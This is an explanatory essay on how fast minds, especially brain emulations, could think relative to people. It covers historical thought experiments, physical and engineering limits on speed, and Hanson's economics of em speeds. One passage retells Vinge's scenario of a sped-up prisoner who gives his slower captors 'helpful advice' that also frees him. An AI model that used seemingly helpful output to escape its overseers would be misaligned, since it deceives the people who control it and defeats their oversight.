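# Subjective speed differences between fast and slow minds

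## What it means for one mind to run faster than another

Two minds differ in subjective speed when one does more thinking than the other in the same amount of clock time, an idea that is older than computers. The differences are small among people but could be enormous among minds that run as software, because the same program runs faster on faster hardware. Writers have imagined minds that think a thousand or a million times as fast as a person.

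### Von Baer's month-long lives

In an October 1860 lecture to the Russian Entomological Society, the biologist Karl Ernst von Baer gave an account of what it means for one mind to run faster than another. He argued that people measure time by how long a sense impression takes to reach consciousness. He put this at between a sixth and a tenth of a second, which would give a person six to ten moments every second. Part of his evidence came from a fall he had when a jolt threw him out of a cab. On the way down he noticed that nothing was holding him up, then that something soft was brushing his side, and then he hoped his foot would not end up under him. He did not perceive the landing. He gave the height as two and a half feet. A fall from that height lasts about 0.4 seconds, or two to four of his moments, which fits the three thoughts he reported.

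Von Baer then imagined changing this unit while the rest of nature stayed the same. Suppose a human life lasted 29 days instead of 80 years, but pulse and senses ran a thousand times faster, so the life held as many moments as before. Such a person could follow a musket ball in flight. He would know of winter only from old books, and might doubt them. If he was born at new moon, he would watch the moon grow, shrink and disappear, and conclude that the nights would stay dark forever. If his life were shortened by another factor of a thousand, it would last about 40 minutes. Grass and flowers would seem permanent, and animals would move too slowly for him to see the motion. A philosopher born at six on a summer evening would warn his grandchildren that the sun was about to go out. Von Baer also imagined a person slowed a thousandfold, who would live 80,000 years and experience a year as if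 it were eight and three-quarter hours. Slowed a millionfold, he would have 189 perceptions a year and see the sun as a glowing arch across the sky.

The moral von Baer drew was about natural history: things look permanent only because the human unit of time is so short. William James borrowed the example for his 1890 textbook of psychology, where it supports the claim that creatures may differ enormously in how much duration they feel at once and how finely they divide it. (James slipped on one of the sums. He has seasons pass like quarters of an hour for the slow being, but a thousandfold slowdown leaves a season more than two hours long.)

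Von Baer changed both the rate of living and the length of life. The man he imagined living for only a month knows nothing of winter because he dies young, not because he is fast. A software mind need not die after a fixed number of thoughts. One that ran a thousand times faster than a person and kept running would see every winter, and would have about 250 years' worth of human thinking time in each.

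James adds a useful condition on what counts as a plain speed-up. He imagined someone who notices ten stages in a process where he used to notice one, and whose impressions also fade ten times as fast. The stretch of time this person feels as "now" keeps its usual length for him and holds as many distinguishable events as before, but it covers only a tenth as much of what is going on outside. If the noticing became finer and the fading stayed the same, the result would be a different kind of mind and not a faster version of the old one. (How long an experience *feels* is a further question, on which theories disagree.)

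### The sped-up prisoner and "speed superintelligence"

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) asked readers to imagine being imprisoned in their own house, with only a limited data link to captors who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that the prisoner, over some years of his own time, would come up with "helpful advice" that also set him free. Ten of those years would last a little over five minutes on the captors' clock. Vinge called this fast kind of mind "weak superhumanity" and guessed that it would burn out within a few weeks of outside time. At a million to one, three weeks of outside time would be more than 57,000 years for the fast mind.

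The usual name today for such a faster mind, "speed superintelligence", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Pablo paraphrases the book's definition in *Speed superintelligence*, a wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, as a mind that has the abilities of a typical human mind but uses them much faster.

Bostrom's simplest example is a whole brain emulation on fast hardware. An emulation is a software copy of a particular human brain that behaves as the original would. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a post from an online group that read Bostrom's book together, divides making one into scanning a brain in enough detail, translating the scans into a model, and running the model on a large enough computer. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, but the speed question does not depend on emulation succeeding, since any other mind that runs as software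 would also run faster on a faster machine.

Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* quotes Bostrom's description of an emulation that runs at ten thousand times human speed, reads a book in seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. These figures are roughly correct, since four hours at ten thousand to one are about four and a half years, and eight hours at a million to one are a little over 900. Bostrom is less careful when he says the fast mind would watch a friend's dropped teacup sink toward the carpet for several hours. A one-metre fall takes 0.45 seconds, or an hour and a quarter at ten thousand times human speed. For the fall to seem to last three hours, the cup would have to drop nearly six metres.

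In *Superintelligence*, an essay published five years before the book of the same title, Bostrom (2009) described human brain power as arguably the main factor limiting how fast civilization develops. This explains part of the interest in faster minds, which would ease that limit if he is right, but only where thinking is what takes the time. A thesis that depends on a year of crop trials, for example, would still take a year.

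### The speed ratio

Speed has an exact meaning for a brain emulation. The computer advances its model of the brain in small steps. If each step represents a millisecond of brain activity and takes a microsecond to compute, the emulation simulates 1,000 seconds of brain activity per second of real time, so its *speed ratio*, *k*, is 1,000. An ordinary human brain has *k* = 1.

*Calendar time* is time by an ordinary clock, the same for everyone in one place. *Subjective time* is calendar time multiplied by the speed ratio:

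subjective time = k × calendar time

Subjective time measures how much thinking fits into an interval. It leaves open how long the interval feels.

| Speed ratio k | A calendar year holds | A subjective year takes | A calendar second holds | A 40-year career takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 years | 36.5 days | 10 seconds | 4 years |
| 100 | a century | 3.7 days | 1 min 40 s | 146 days |
| 1,000 | a millennium | 8 h 46 min | 16 min 40 s | 15 days |
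| 1,000,000 | a million years | 32 seconds | 11.6 days | 21 minutes |

The ratio can also fall below one. Vinge mentions that weak hardware might support a human-equivalent mind if we accepted that it would run slowly, and a paused emulation has k = 0. The ratio can vary over a life, too. An emulation that runs at k = 1,000 for one day and is paused for the rest of the year lives 2.7 subjective years in that year.

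How fast one mind seems to another depends only on the ratio of their speeds. A mind running at 1,000 times human speed sees a mind running at 100 times human speed move at a tenth of normal speed, just as a mind running at 10 times human speed sees an ordinary person. If everything sped up equally, nothing would change, as Sandberg points out in *There is plenty of time at the bottom* (2018), a paper on the economics and ethics of faster computation. Speeding something up means making more of it happen relative to other things, or making it happen before something it would otherwise have followed.

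For most purposes the "other things" are people, so some figures for people are useful. An adult who presses a button when a light comes on takes roughly a quarter of a second. Conversational English runs at about 150 words a minute, or 0.4 seconds a word, and silent reading at about 240 words a minute. The reading figure has hardly moved since von Baer's day. He cites the physiologist Gabriel Valentin, who counted the characters he got through while correcting his own proofs and arrived at 15 to 30 a second. At six characters to the word, that is 150 to 300 words a minute. (Von Baer objected, correctly, that people take in whole words and not single letters, but this does not affect the rate.)

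| What a person does | Calendar time | At k = 10 | At k = 100 | At k = 1,000 | At k = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacts to a light | 0.25 s | 2.5 s | 25 s | 4 min 10 s | 2.9 days |
| Speaks one word | 0.4 s | 4 s | 40 s | 6 min 40 s | 4.6 days |
| Reads a 300-word page | 75 s | 12.5 min | 2 h 5 min | 20 h 50 min | 2.4 years |

Some animals have faster vision than people. Certain flies can still see a lamp flicker at more than 200 flashes a second, while people see a steady light from around 60. But we can't infer from the fly's vision alone how fast its mind as a whole runs compared with ours. Von Baer made a similar mistake when he inferred from rabbits' quick pulse that they experience much more in an hour than cattle do.

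### Speed, copies and quality

The factor k measures *serial speed*, the rate at which one train of thought advances, so running more copies of a mind does not raise it. A thousand emulations at k = 1 and one emulation at k = 1,000 both produce a thousand subjective years of thought in a calendar year. But each of the thousand has aged only one year and learned what a person can learn in that time, while the single fast mind has a thousand years of its own work to build on.

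Adding processors speeds up some tasks much more than others. One processor needs 1,023 additions in a row to add up 1,024 numbers, but 512 processors can finish in ten rounds by adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the sums in pairs. Sandberg contrasts such sums with calculating the paths of three bodies under one another's gravity, where each position depends on the ones before it, so extra processors help little. Let T be the total number of steps in a task, and C the length of its longest chain of steps in which each needs the result of the last. No number of processors can finish in less time than C steps take, so parallel work can speed up the task by a factor of at most T/C. This limit is about 100 for the addition and 1 for a task that is one long chain. A processor that runs k times faster completes even that chain in 1/k of the time.

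*Superintelligence 5*, a later post from the same reading group, gives a more everyday example. A person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet ten times sooner, whereas ten people searching side by side find it only a little sooner than one would. The post concludes that a fast mind can do anything a comparable group can, at least as well, because the group has to divide up the work and communicate. It considers one exception, the group's variety of knowledge and approaches, but plays this down by arguing that one fast system could take different approaches at different times. That reply seems inadequate for an emulation of one particular person, since more time lets someone read more widely but may not free them from their own habits of thought.

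There is some rough historical evidence on what adding more scientists achieves. In a comment under the post, PhilGoetz reported, from four lists of significant advances, that output per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000, and guessed that the number of scientists rose by about as much. Goetz blamed the way science is organized, saying the community cannot absorb most of what its members find. Others replied that earlier scientists had picked the easy problems. A single fast scientist would avoid much of the difficulty Goetz describes, having no colleagues to keep up with, but if the others are right, would meet the same hard problems and slow down too.

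Quality of thought is separate from speed. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living as a dog. At k = 1,000 the experiment would take one calendar year, and few people would expect it to produce much insight. Vinge reserved the term "strong superhumanity" for minds that differ from ours by more than clock speed. Bostrom's corresponding term is quality superintelligence, which Pablo and Leo define in *Quality superintelligence* as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but "qualitatively much more intelligent".

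Speed and quality are harder to separate in minds near the human level than in a dog's, because a person with a hundred times as long to read, check and revise will usually produce better work. Speed can also lead to quality indirectly. *Superintelligence 5* summarizes Bostrom's view that fast minds, large groups of minds and better minds differ in what they can do directly, but any of them could eventually produce the others. For instance, fast researchers could design a better mind. This indirect route seems to need a certain quality of thought at the start, since a dog could not design a better mind however much time it had.

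### Minds with no brain to compare

An emulation has an exact speed ratio because the simulation tracks simulated time, which can be divided by calendar time whatever the emulation is thinking about. A mind that doesn't simulate a brain has no such measure, so the best available substitute is to time a person and the machine on the same task and divide. The result depends on the task. A system might do arithmetic a billion times faster than a person, read ten thousand times faster, and take as long as a person to plan a journey. Current language models are similarly uneven, since they exceed human speed by a much larger factor when reading than when writing. One can still call such a system fast, and the ratio for a single job may be all that anyone needs, but no single value of k converts its calendar years into subjective ones. The statement "it lived a thousand years last year" has a definite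 meaning for an emulation at k = 1,000, but it has none for this system until someone specifies which activity counts as living.

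## Physical limits on the speed of thought

A mind has to run on some machine, and a machine can change state only so many times a second. Quantum mechanics sets the highest limit on that rate. Chemistry, heat and the speed of light set lower limits, and existing machines run far below all of them. These limits apply to any computer, but emulations are the clearest examples because their speed ratio, k, is exact.

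### The fastest possible switch

To compute, a physical system has to pass from one state to another, distinguishable one. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that such a step takes at least

t = πħ / 2E

where E is the system's average energy above its lowest possible state and ħ is Planck's reduced constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Twice the energy allows steps twice as fast. An older bound, by Mandelstam and Tamm, has the same form but uses the spread of the system's energy instead of the average. Levitin and Toffoli (2009), in *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, note that the bounds coincide when spread and average are equal, and that some systems then reach them exactly.

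Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, calculated the maximum speed of a one-kilogram, one-litre computer that uses all its mass as energy for computation. By E = mc², that is 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, enough for 5.4258 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. The computer would be a plasma at nearly 600 million degrees. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the power output of the Sun. A later analysis, *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing*, lowers the limit by three orders of magnitude for parallel computation and nine for serial.

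Lloyd's number is also a poor guide to how fast such a machine could think. It is a total across about 10³¹ bits, and it stays the same whether the energy is divided among a few fast gates or many slow ones. Light takes a third of a nanosecond to cross the computer, which is ten centimetres wide. A train of thought that needed data from the whole memory at every step could therefore take only about three billion steps a second, roughly the clock rate of an ordinary laptop.

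Matter made of atoms has a much lower limit. By the Margolus–Levitin formula, a step that lasts a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds) needs about one electronvolt of energy. A step ten times faster would need about ten, and the bond between two carbon atoms breaks at about 3.6. This is roughly why Sandberg puts the limit for molecular machines at 10¹⁵ transitions a second. Lloyd arrives at the same rate per bit for what he calls ordinary matter.

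Semiconductor and optical devices can switch in about a picosecond, a thousand times slower than the hard physical limit. Sandberg puts current computers about five orders of magnitude below that limit, which fits a processor's clock rate better than the speed of a single device. A signal has to pass through a chain of switches within each clock cycle, so a chip with picosecond switches still runs at only a few billion cycles a second.

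### Heat

Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1 before. The laws of motion never merge two physical states into one, so the difference between the two starting states must be carried away in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that each erased bit must release at least k_B T ln 2 of heat, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant (unrelated to the speed ratio k). At a room temperature of 300 kelvins, this is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The minimum applies only to operations that lose information. A NOT gate, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, loses none and could in principle run without giving off any heat.

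Ordinary chips waste far more energy than Landauer's minimum. They represent a bit by the charge on a tiny capacitor, and charging a capacitance C to a voltage V through a switch turns ½CV² into heat, however slowly the chip runs. The charging repeats every clock cycle, so power rises in proportion to clock rate. In practice it rises faster, because transistors need a higher voltage to switch sooner and the loss grows with the square of the voltage. *RENESIS* (2026), a paper on a design tool for low-energy circuits, puts the energy of an ordinary switching event about six orders of magnitude above Landauer's minimum.

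Suppose an emulation needs 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations per subjective second and each operation erases a thousand bits. Both figures are illustrative. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) cites estimates from 10¹⁵ to 10³⁰ operations, because nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs. At Landauer's minimum, this emulation would give off 2.9 watts at k = 1, less than a human brain's 20 watts or so. On chips a million times less efficient, it would give off 2.9 megawatts at k = 1 and 2.9 gigawatts at k = 1,000. At k = 1,000,000 it would need 2.9 terawatts, nearly as much electricity as the world uses.

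Reversible computing avoids much of this heat by recovering the charge and by not erasing intermediate results. The circuit raises the capacitor's voltage gradually over a time T, rather than connecting it to the full voltage at once, and later lets the charge flow back into the power supply. Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial (2026), in *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock*, give the energy loss as 2RC/T times that of ordinary switching, where R is the resistance of the switch. A ramp that lasts 20 times RC therefore loses a tenth as much energy as ordinary switching. Slower machines use less energy per operation. A reversible machine that runs ten times faster loses ten times as much energy on each operation and performs ten times as many in the same time, so it gives off a hundred times the heat.

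The energy savings so far are modest. Łukowski and colleagues simulated such circuits in a modern manufacturing process and found that, at reduced clock rates, they used as little as about a fifth of the energy of ordinary ones. Some losses do not shrink with a slower ramp. For example, the transistor that returns the charge stops conducting below a certain voltage, so it cannot return the last of the charge.

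The physicist Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that reversible steps alone can carry out any computation, but the computer has to store its intermediate results until it can undo them, and undoing them takes extra steps. In *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, Thumann and Soloveichik (2026) studied computations that form a single chain of steps and have limited memory, and proved that for long chains the schedule that uses the least energy repeats a fully reversible stretch followed by one erasure. A train of thought closely resembles such a chain, so a mind with finite memory would probably use the least energy if it occasionally erased information.

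In *The Age of Em*, a forecast of a society of brain emulations, or "ems", the economist Robin Hanson (2016) expects ems on reversible hardware to use much less energy than human brains do at the same speed. He also expects the cost of running an em to stay proportional to its speed up to at least a million times human speed. These expectations fit together only if the extra speed comes from using more processors, since running each processor faster would raise the energy per thought. There is a lot of room to add processors because a brain's 86 billion neurons all work at once. A designer can speed up the emulation by giving each processor fewer neurons to simulate, down to a single neuron or a small piece of one, but the added processors take up more space.

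### Why a fast mind must be small

A signal takes about ten milliseconds to cross a human brain. In an emulation at speed ratio k, the same signal has to get from one part of the computer to another in 10/k milliseconds, and it can't travel faster than light. If one part must send a signal to another within a cycle of length t, the two can't be more than c × t apart, or half that if the sender needs an answer within the cycle. The table combines this limit with the heat of the emulation that needs 10¹⁸ operations per subjective second.

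| Speed ratio k | Time for a signal to cross the mind | Greatest width | Heat at Landauer's minimum | Heat at today's switching energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 ms | 3,000 km | 2.9 W | 2.9 MW |
| 1,000 | 10 μs | 3 km | 2.9 kW | 2.9 GW |
| 1,000,000 | 10 ns | 3 m | 2.9 MW | 2.9 TW |
| 1,000,000,000 | 10 ps | 3 mm | 2.9 GW | 2,900 TW |

A faster emulation produces more heat and has to fit in a smaller space. When the speedup k rises from 1,000 to 1,000,000, the heat grows a thousandfold and the largest possible volume shrinks by a factor of a billion. Even an emulation at the bottom of the range of estimates, with 10¹⁵ operations per subjective second, would be very hard to cool at k = 1,000,000 on today's chips. It would give off 2.9 gigawatts inside a ball three metres across, which is about as much heat as the core of a large nuclear reactor produces in a larger volume.

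Real networks are also much slower than light. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, simulated 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. A single hop between its nodes takes 1.07 microseconds, long enough for light to travel 320 metres. Neighbouring neurons can affect each other within about a millisecond. If two such neurons are on different nodes, k can't exceed about 900 on this network, however fast the processors are. Signals between distant neurons have more time to arrive. In this simulation, spikes (the brief pulses by which neurons signal) have on average 76 time steps to reach their destination, and the software uses that time to send them while the processors go on computing.

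### Neurons and transistors

A popular argument for very fast minds is based on the speeds of the parts of brains and computers. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a processor ticks several billion times a second, about ten million times as often. Nerve fibres carry signals at up to about 120 metres a second, and light is 2.5 million times faster. By this argument, an electronic mind should be able to run millions of times faster than a brain.

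The trouble is that one tick of a processor does not do the work of one neuron. Zanichelli and colleagues give the cost of several standard models. The simplest treats a neuron as a leaky store of charge that fires when it is full, and takes 4 to 40 operations per millisecond of brain time. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which follows the flow of sodium and potassium through the cell membrane, takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand. Suppose every neuron had its own processor, performing one operation per nanosecond. A neuron that needed 1,000 operations per millisecond would run at k = 1,000, and one that needed 40 would run at k = 25,000. So most of the factor of ten million is gone before any spike has left its neuron. (Specialized circuits could win some of it back by doing several of the operations at once.)

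Delivering the spikes is harder than calculating them. A neuron in the cortex receives spikes through thousands of connections, called synapses, whose data are scattered across the computer's memory. In *Digital Twin Brain*, Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found that memory and communication, not arithmetic, limited their simulation of a whole human brain. Feng and colleagues report that the average message between processors in their own simulation was only 357 bytes, too short to use more than about 4.4% of a network link's capacity.

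Faster arithmetic would not help much with this, although arithmetic has improved most. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, peak processing power has tripled, while memory bandwidth has grown 1.6-fold and bandwidth between chips 1.4-fold. Over twenty years, those rates multiply processing power by 59,000, memory bandwidth by 110 and bandwidth between chips by 29.

Heat and data movement do not completely refute the popular argument. Switching energy could still fall a long way before reaching Landauer's minimum, and a chip can keep each synapse's data next to the circuit that uses it, as a brain does. But the speed of the parts gives only a very loose upper limit on k.

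### What engineers have built

The fastest artificial neurons run thousands of times faster than biological ones, but only in small networks. The largest simulations are slower than the brain.

| System | Neurons | Synapses | Speed ratio k |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrainScaleS, one silicon wafer | up to 200,000 | 44 million | 10,000 |
| BrainScaleS-2, one chip | 512 | 131,072 | 1,000 |
| Patch of cortex on four Graphcore chips (2026) | 77,000 | 300 million | 22.7 |
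| Mouse cortex on the Fugaku supercomputer (2025) | almost 10 million | 26 billion | 0.03 |
| Human-scale model on about 14,000 graphics processors (2023) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 0.008 to 0.015 |

BrainScaleS is a family of *neuromorphic* chips, which imitate nerve cells in hardware. Each neuron is a small analog circuit whose voltage builds up, leaks away and sets off a pulse much as a real neuron's does, so the chip does not calculate the voltage. The circuit's transistors and capacitors determine how fast the voltage changes. *Neuromorphic Hardware In The Loop* (2017) gives a speedup of 10,000 for the wafer-scale system, and *Verification and Design Methods for the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic Hardware System* (2020) gives a range of 1,000 to 10,000. The newer BrainScaleS-2 runs at 1,000 times biological speed, according to *A Scalable Approach to Modeling on Accelerated Neuromorphic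 Hardware* (2022).

*Brain-Inspired Hardware for Artificial Intelligence* (2019) adds that the speedup of BrainScaleS-2 does not depend on the size of the network. This is true of the neurons, because each has its own circuit, so adding more does not slow the others. The claim is less convincing for a whole brain, because pulses travel between chips as digital messages, with the usual delays. *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators* (Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a model of one square millimetre of cortex would need more than 2,000 BrainScaleS-2 chips. At the same number of synapses per chip, 100 trillion synapses would need about 760 million chips.

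That square millimetre is also the standard speed test for digital simulations. SpiNNaker, a machine with thousands of small processor cores, ran it in exactly real time in 2019. In 2023, a graphics card reached 3.7 times real time and a cluster of reprogrammable chips reached 20 times. Schöfmann and colleagues set the current record of 22.7 times, using chips that keep memory beside every processor core. When they doubled the number of chips from four to eight, the simulation's top speed fell to 15.6 times real time. They report that updating the neurons took the smallest share of the running time, so the extra processors had little to speed up.

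The mouse simulation is slow partly because it models each neuron with hundreds of compartments. Anton Arkhipov of the Allen Institute, one of its creators, told the technology news site GeekWire that 32 times slower than real time was impressive for a model of this kind, and that much smaller ones often run thousands of times slower. The human-scale model of Lu and colleagues has far simpler neurons. It took 65 seconds to simulate one second when the neurons fired about 7 times a second on average, and 118.8 seconds when they fired 30 times a second, because the same hardware had more spikes to handle.

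None of these systems is an emulation of anyone. The mouse model cannot rewire its own connections the way a learning brain does, and it omits the chemicals that adjust how whole groups of neurons respond. Adding these features would take more computation, so a real emulation on the same machines would probably run slower than the measured ratios suggest.

### Which speed ratios remain possible

At a speedup of k = 10¹², a millisecond nerve impulse would have to take only a femtosecond, the time ordinary matter needs for a single transition. The whole mind would have to fit within a width of three micrometres. A diamond cube of that width contains about five trillion atoms, fewer than a brain has synapses. An emulation made of atoms therefore could not run at such speeds.

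A ratio of a billion is almost certainly impossible too. Even with 10¹⁵ operations per subjective second and each erasure using Landauer's minimum energy, the emulation would give off 2.9 megawatts of heat from a ball three millimetres across. Reversible circuits would not help much, because they save energy by running slowly, and here they would have to switch about as fast as any known device can.

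No one has shown that a speed ratio of a million between two minds, as in Vinge's story of the prisoner, is achievable. No law of physics forbids it, but the faster mind would need a machine no more than a few metres across that wasted far less energy per operation than today's chips. Hanson's expectation that cost stays proportional to speed all the way up to that ratio therefore depends on hardware that nobody has built.

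Ratios of 1,000 to 10,000 are more plausible, because BrainScaleS neurons already run that fast, but it remains unproven whether a hundred trillion synapses can keep up with one another at such speeds. Ratios up to about 100 look attainable if emulation works at all and needs only fairly simple neurons. Digital simulations of a small patch of cortex are within a factor of five of that speed, but human-scale simulations would have to become about a hundred times faster just to reach k = 1. Zanichelli and colleagues think real-time emulation of a human brain may be feasible in the not-too-distant future on a very large cluster.

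All of this depends on how much detail an emulation needs. If an emulation needs 10³⁰ operations per subjective second, a conventional digital computer would give off 2.9 terawatts of heat at k = 1 even if it erased every bit at Landauer's minimum, and no emulation on such a machine would be fast. A mind that did not copy a brain might need far fewer operations than either extreme, and could then run faster on the same hardware.

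## What speed costs and which speeds minds would choose

A mind that could run a thousand times faster than a person might still find that speed too expensive or of no use. In Hanson's economic analysis, ems (emulated human brains) choose a speed by weighing the cost of the hardware against the speed's value to them, which depends on their work and contacts.

### The cost formula

An em has to pay for computing, which costs more at higher speeds, and for storing its mind, which doesn't, since a slow em has as many memories as a fast one. Let p be the yearly cost of computing at human speed and M the yearly cost of storage. At speed ratio k, an em costs

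C(k) = M + pk

per calendar year. It lives k subjective years in that time, so each of them costs

C(k) / k = p + M/k.

Hanson expects about half of the computing bill to go to renting hardware and the other half to energy and cooling. Suppose, for illustration, that p is $1,000 and M is a tenth of a cent.

| Speed ratio k | Cost per calendar year | Cost per subjective year |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | $1 billion | $1,000 |
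| 1,000 | $1 million | $1,000 |
| 1 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.001 | $1.00 | $1,001 |
| 0.000001 | $0.002 | $2,000 |
| 0.000000001 | $0.001 | about $1 million |

Over most of this range, a given amount of thinking costs the same at any speed. Ten subjective years cost $10,000 at both k = 1 and k = 1,000, but at k = 1,000 they take less than four calendar days.

The formula assumes that doubling an em's speed doubles its computing cost. This is plausible because brains are highly parallel, but it must fail at some speed. Hanson calls the highest speed at which it still roughly holds the "top cheap" speed. Above that, raising speed by 1% raises the cost by more than 1%, and the extra cost grows without limit as the em approaches the fastest possible speed.

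In *Scales*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, Hanson argues that the top cheap speed could be at least a million. Real neurons take at least 20 milliseconds to react, while the fastest circuits switch in about 1.5 picoseconds. A program that took 10,000 switching times to compute a neuron's response would run about a million times faster than the brain. Ten thousand steps is a reasonable allowance, but an ordinary processor running at three billion cycles a second would need 3.3 microseconds for them, which gives a top cheap speed of about 6,000. Hanson concedes that the figure could be lower than a million where energy and cooling are expensive.

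Storage sets a limit at the slow end. Grace (2015), in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, explains how Hanson estimated it. Halving an em's speed nearly halves its cost as long as computing makes up most of the bill. At k = M/p, where computing and storage cost the same, halving the speed saves only a quarter, and halving it again saves a sixth of what is left. Slowing down further soon stops being worth it. From estimates of the brain's memory and computing power, Hanson put this floor between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle estimate of a ten-billionth. An em that had run at the middle speed since the Big Bang would have lived a little over a year. (Grace gives a thousand years for the fastest of these speeds, but a millionth of 13.8 billion years is nearly 14,000.)

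The estimate assumes that memory and computing keep getting cheaper at about the same rate. If computing became ten times cheaper relative to memory, the floor would be ten times higher, a small change compared with an uncertainty of eight orders of magnitude.

### Reasons to run fast or slow

If a thought costs the same at any speed, it may seem that every em should run at the top cheap speed to finish sooner. The engineer Keith Henson argued for something close to this. In *Henson On Ems*, he compares the brain's equivalent clock rate with a computer's and concludes that a mind could run a million times faster on moderately fast hardware. He thinks people would want this because intelligence attracts mates, but Hanson expects ems to show off with clever speech more than fast speech, because anyone can easily buy speed.

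A better reason not to run at top speed is that many jobs take a fixed amount of calendar time rather than a fixed amount of thought. A crane operator has to watch the crane for an eight-hour shift. Running the operator at k = 1,000 for that shift would cost a thousand times as much as at k = 1, and the operator would spend nearly all of it waiting for the hook to move.

Hanson says an em's reaction time should roughly match the period of the shortest natural swing of the body or machine it controls. Small movable parts of the human body swing back and forth in a fraction of a second, and human reaction times are similar. Smaller bodies have shorter swings, so in the *Introduction* to his book he gives an em at k = 1,000 a robotic body two millimetres tall.

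Conversation takes calendar time too. An em that talks mostly to people has good reason to stay near k = 1, because at k = 1,000 most of the computing time it paid for would go to waiting for the next word. Ems that rarely talk to each other can differ more in speed, since the slower one can move to faster hardware for the occasional meeting. Distance also matters, because a fast em notices signal delays that a slow one doesn't.

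Races push speeds up because a firm competing to finish first may accept these drawbacks. A firm may also accept them if its project would otherwise last for much of the economy's doubling time. If one part of the project falls behind, the firm can speed up the ems working on it, provided that thinking is causing the delay. A negotiator also gains from thinking faster than the other side, though much of that gain is the other side's loss.

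Rest is the easiest thing to speed up, because it takes a fixed amount of subjective time and nobody outside needs to take part. Hanson guesses that an em would work 12 hours of each subjective day. If it works at k = 1,000 and rests at k = 10,000, its 12 hours of rest take 4.3 calendar seconds instead of 43. The em still gets its full rest and mainly loses the company of anyone who stays at working speed, though some readers of Hanson's blog thought this sounded like a rat race.

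### Fast bosses

The strongest case for very fast minds is that they reduce the need for coordination. Two ems can split two related tasks and keep each other informed, or one em running twice as fast can do both. The single em has to switch between tasks and is probably less skilled at each, but it doesn't have to keep anyone informed.

Hanson gives the example of a company with 256 workers and one boss for every four people. It needs 64 line bosses, 16 bosses above them, four above those, and one at the top. A single em running at 21 times the workers' speed could replace all 21 managers in the top three layers for the same computing cost and supervise the 64 line bosses directly.

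The company could make everyone fast, not only the boss. If everyone ran at 16 times the speed, it would need 16 workers, four line bosses and one chief. These 21 minds would do the same work in the same time as the original 321, with far fewer people to coordinate. The smaller company would also save on memory, as critics of the example add, but if the cost formula is right, this saving would be negligible at such speeds.

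Hanson answers that faster ems have to live closer together, on more expensive sites, and that most tasks have a set date and earn little extra for being early. This answer works for companies whose staff watch machines or deal with slower customers. A company might also need 256 different skills, for instance to translate a book into 256 languages. If the work is only thinking and one person could learn all of it, the critics seem to be right that the company should hire fewer, faster workers.

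Hanson expects programmers to run fast. One very fast em (brain emulation), or a small team, might spend a whole subjective lifetime on a single software system. He also expects minds to become inflexible within a few subjective centuries, which would limit how long one em could work on a project.

### Why a thousand

Hanson expects the first ems to run near human speed. According to *Variations*, a later chapter of his book, most soon move to a common speed, somewhere between 250 and 4,000 times human speed. An em running at 1,000 times human speed, which he calls a kilo-em, can keep the same kind of job for a whole career and still meet anyone in its city.

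Career length sets the lower limit on an em's speed. Hanson expects the em economy to double about once a month, and jobs to change as it grows. A career of 100 subjective years takes 36.5 days at k = 1,000, or a little over one doubling. At k = 100 it takes a year, in which the economy grows about four-thousandfold, so the em would have to retrain repeatedly.

Signal delay sets the upper limit on the speeds minds would choose. Kilo-ems, which run at 1,000 times human speed, need to be within about 15 kilometres of each other to meet in virtual reality without noticing a delay. At 10,000 times human speed the limit is 1.5 kilometres, which excludes most of a large city. Hanson expects typical speeds to fall slowly later on, as cities grow and signals take longer to cross them.

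The limit from careers depends on Hanson's forecast that the economy would double every month, whereas the limit from signal delay rests on physics. He bases the forecast on how quickly factories could duplicate their own mass and on the historical trend in growth rates. If the economy doubled every 20 years instead, a career of 100 subjective years would fit into one doubling at k = 5. Ems then wouldn't need to run at k = 1,000 to keep their jobs, though they might do so for other reasons.

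### Clumps of speed and slow retirees

Ems at the same speed can talk easily, so an em that would otherwise choose k = 700 may do better at 1,000 if its colleagues run at that speed. Hanson therefore expects speeds to clump, with each clump about eight times as fast as the one below. Seven standard speeds would cover the range from k = 1 to about 260,000. He also expects faster clumps to have higher status.

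Wider gaps between speeds give each em more partners at its own speed, but narrower gaps let it run closer to the speed that suits its work. With a ratio of eight between neighboring speeds, no em within the range has to run more than a factor of 2.8 from its ideal speed. The same reasoning would also allow a ratio of four or 20, so the exact ratio is much less certain than the prediction that ems' speeds would clump.

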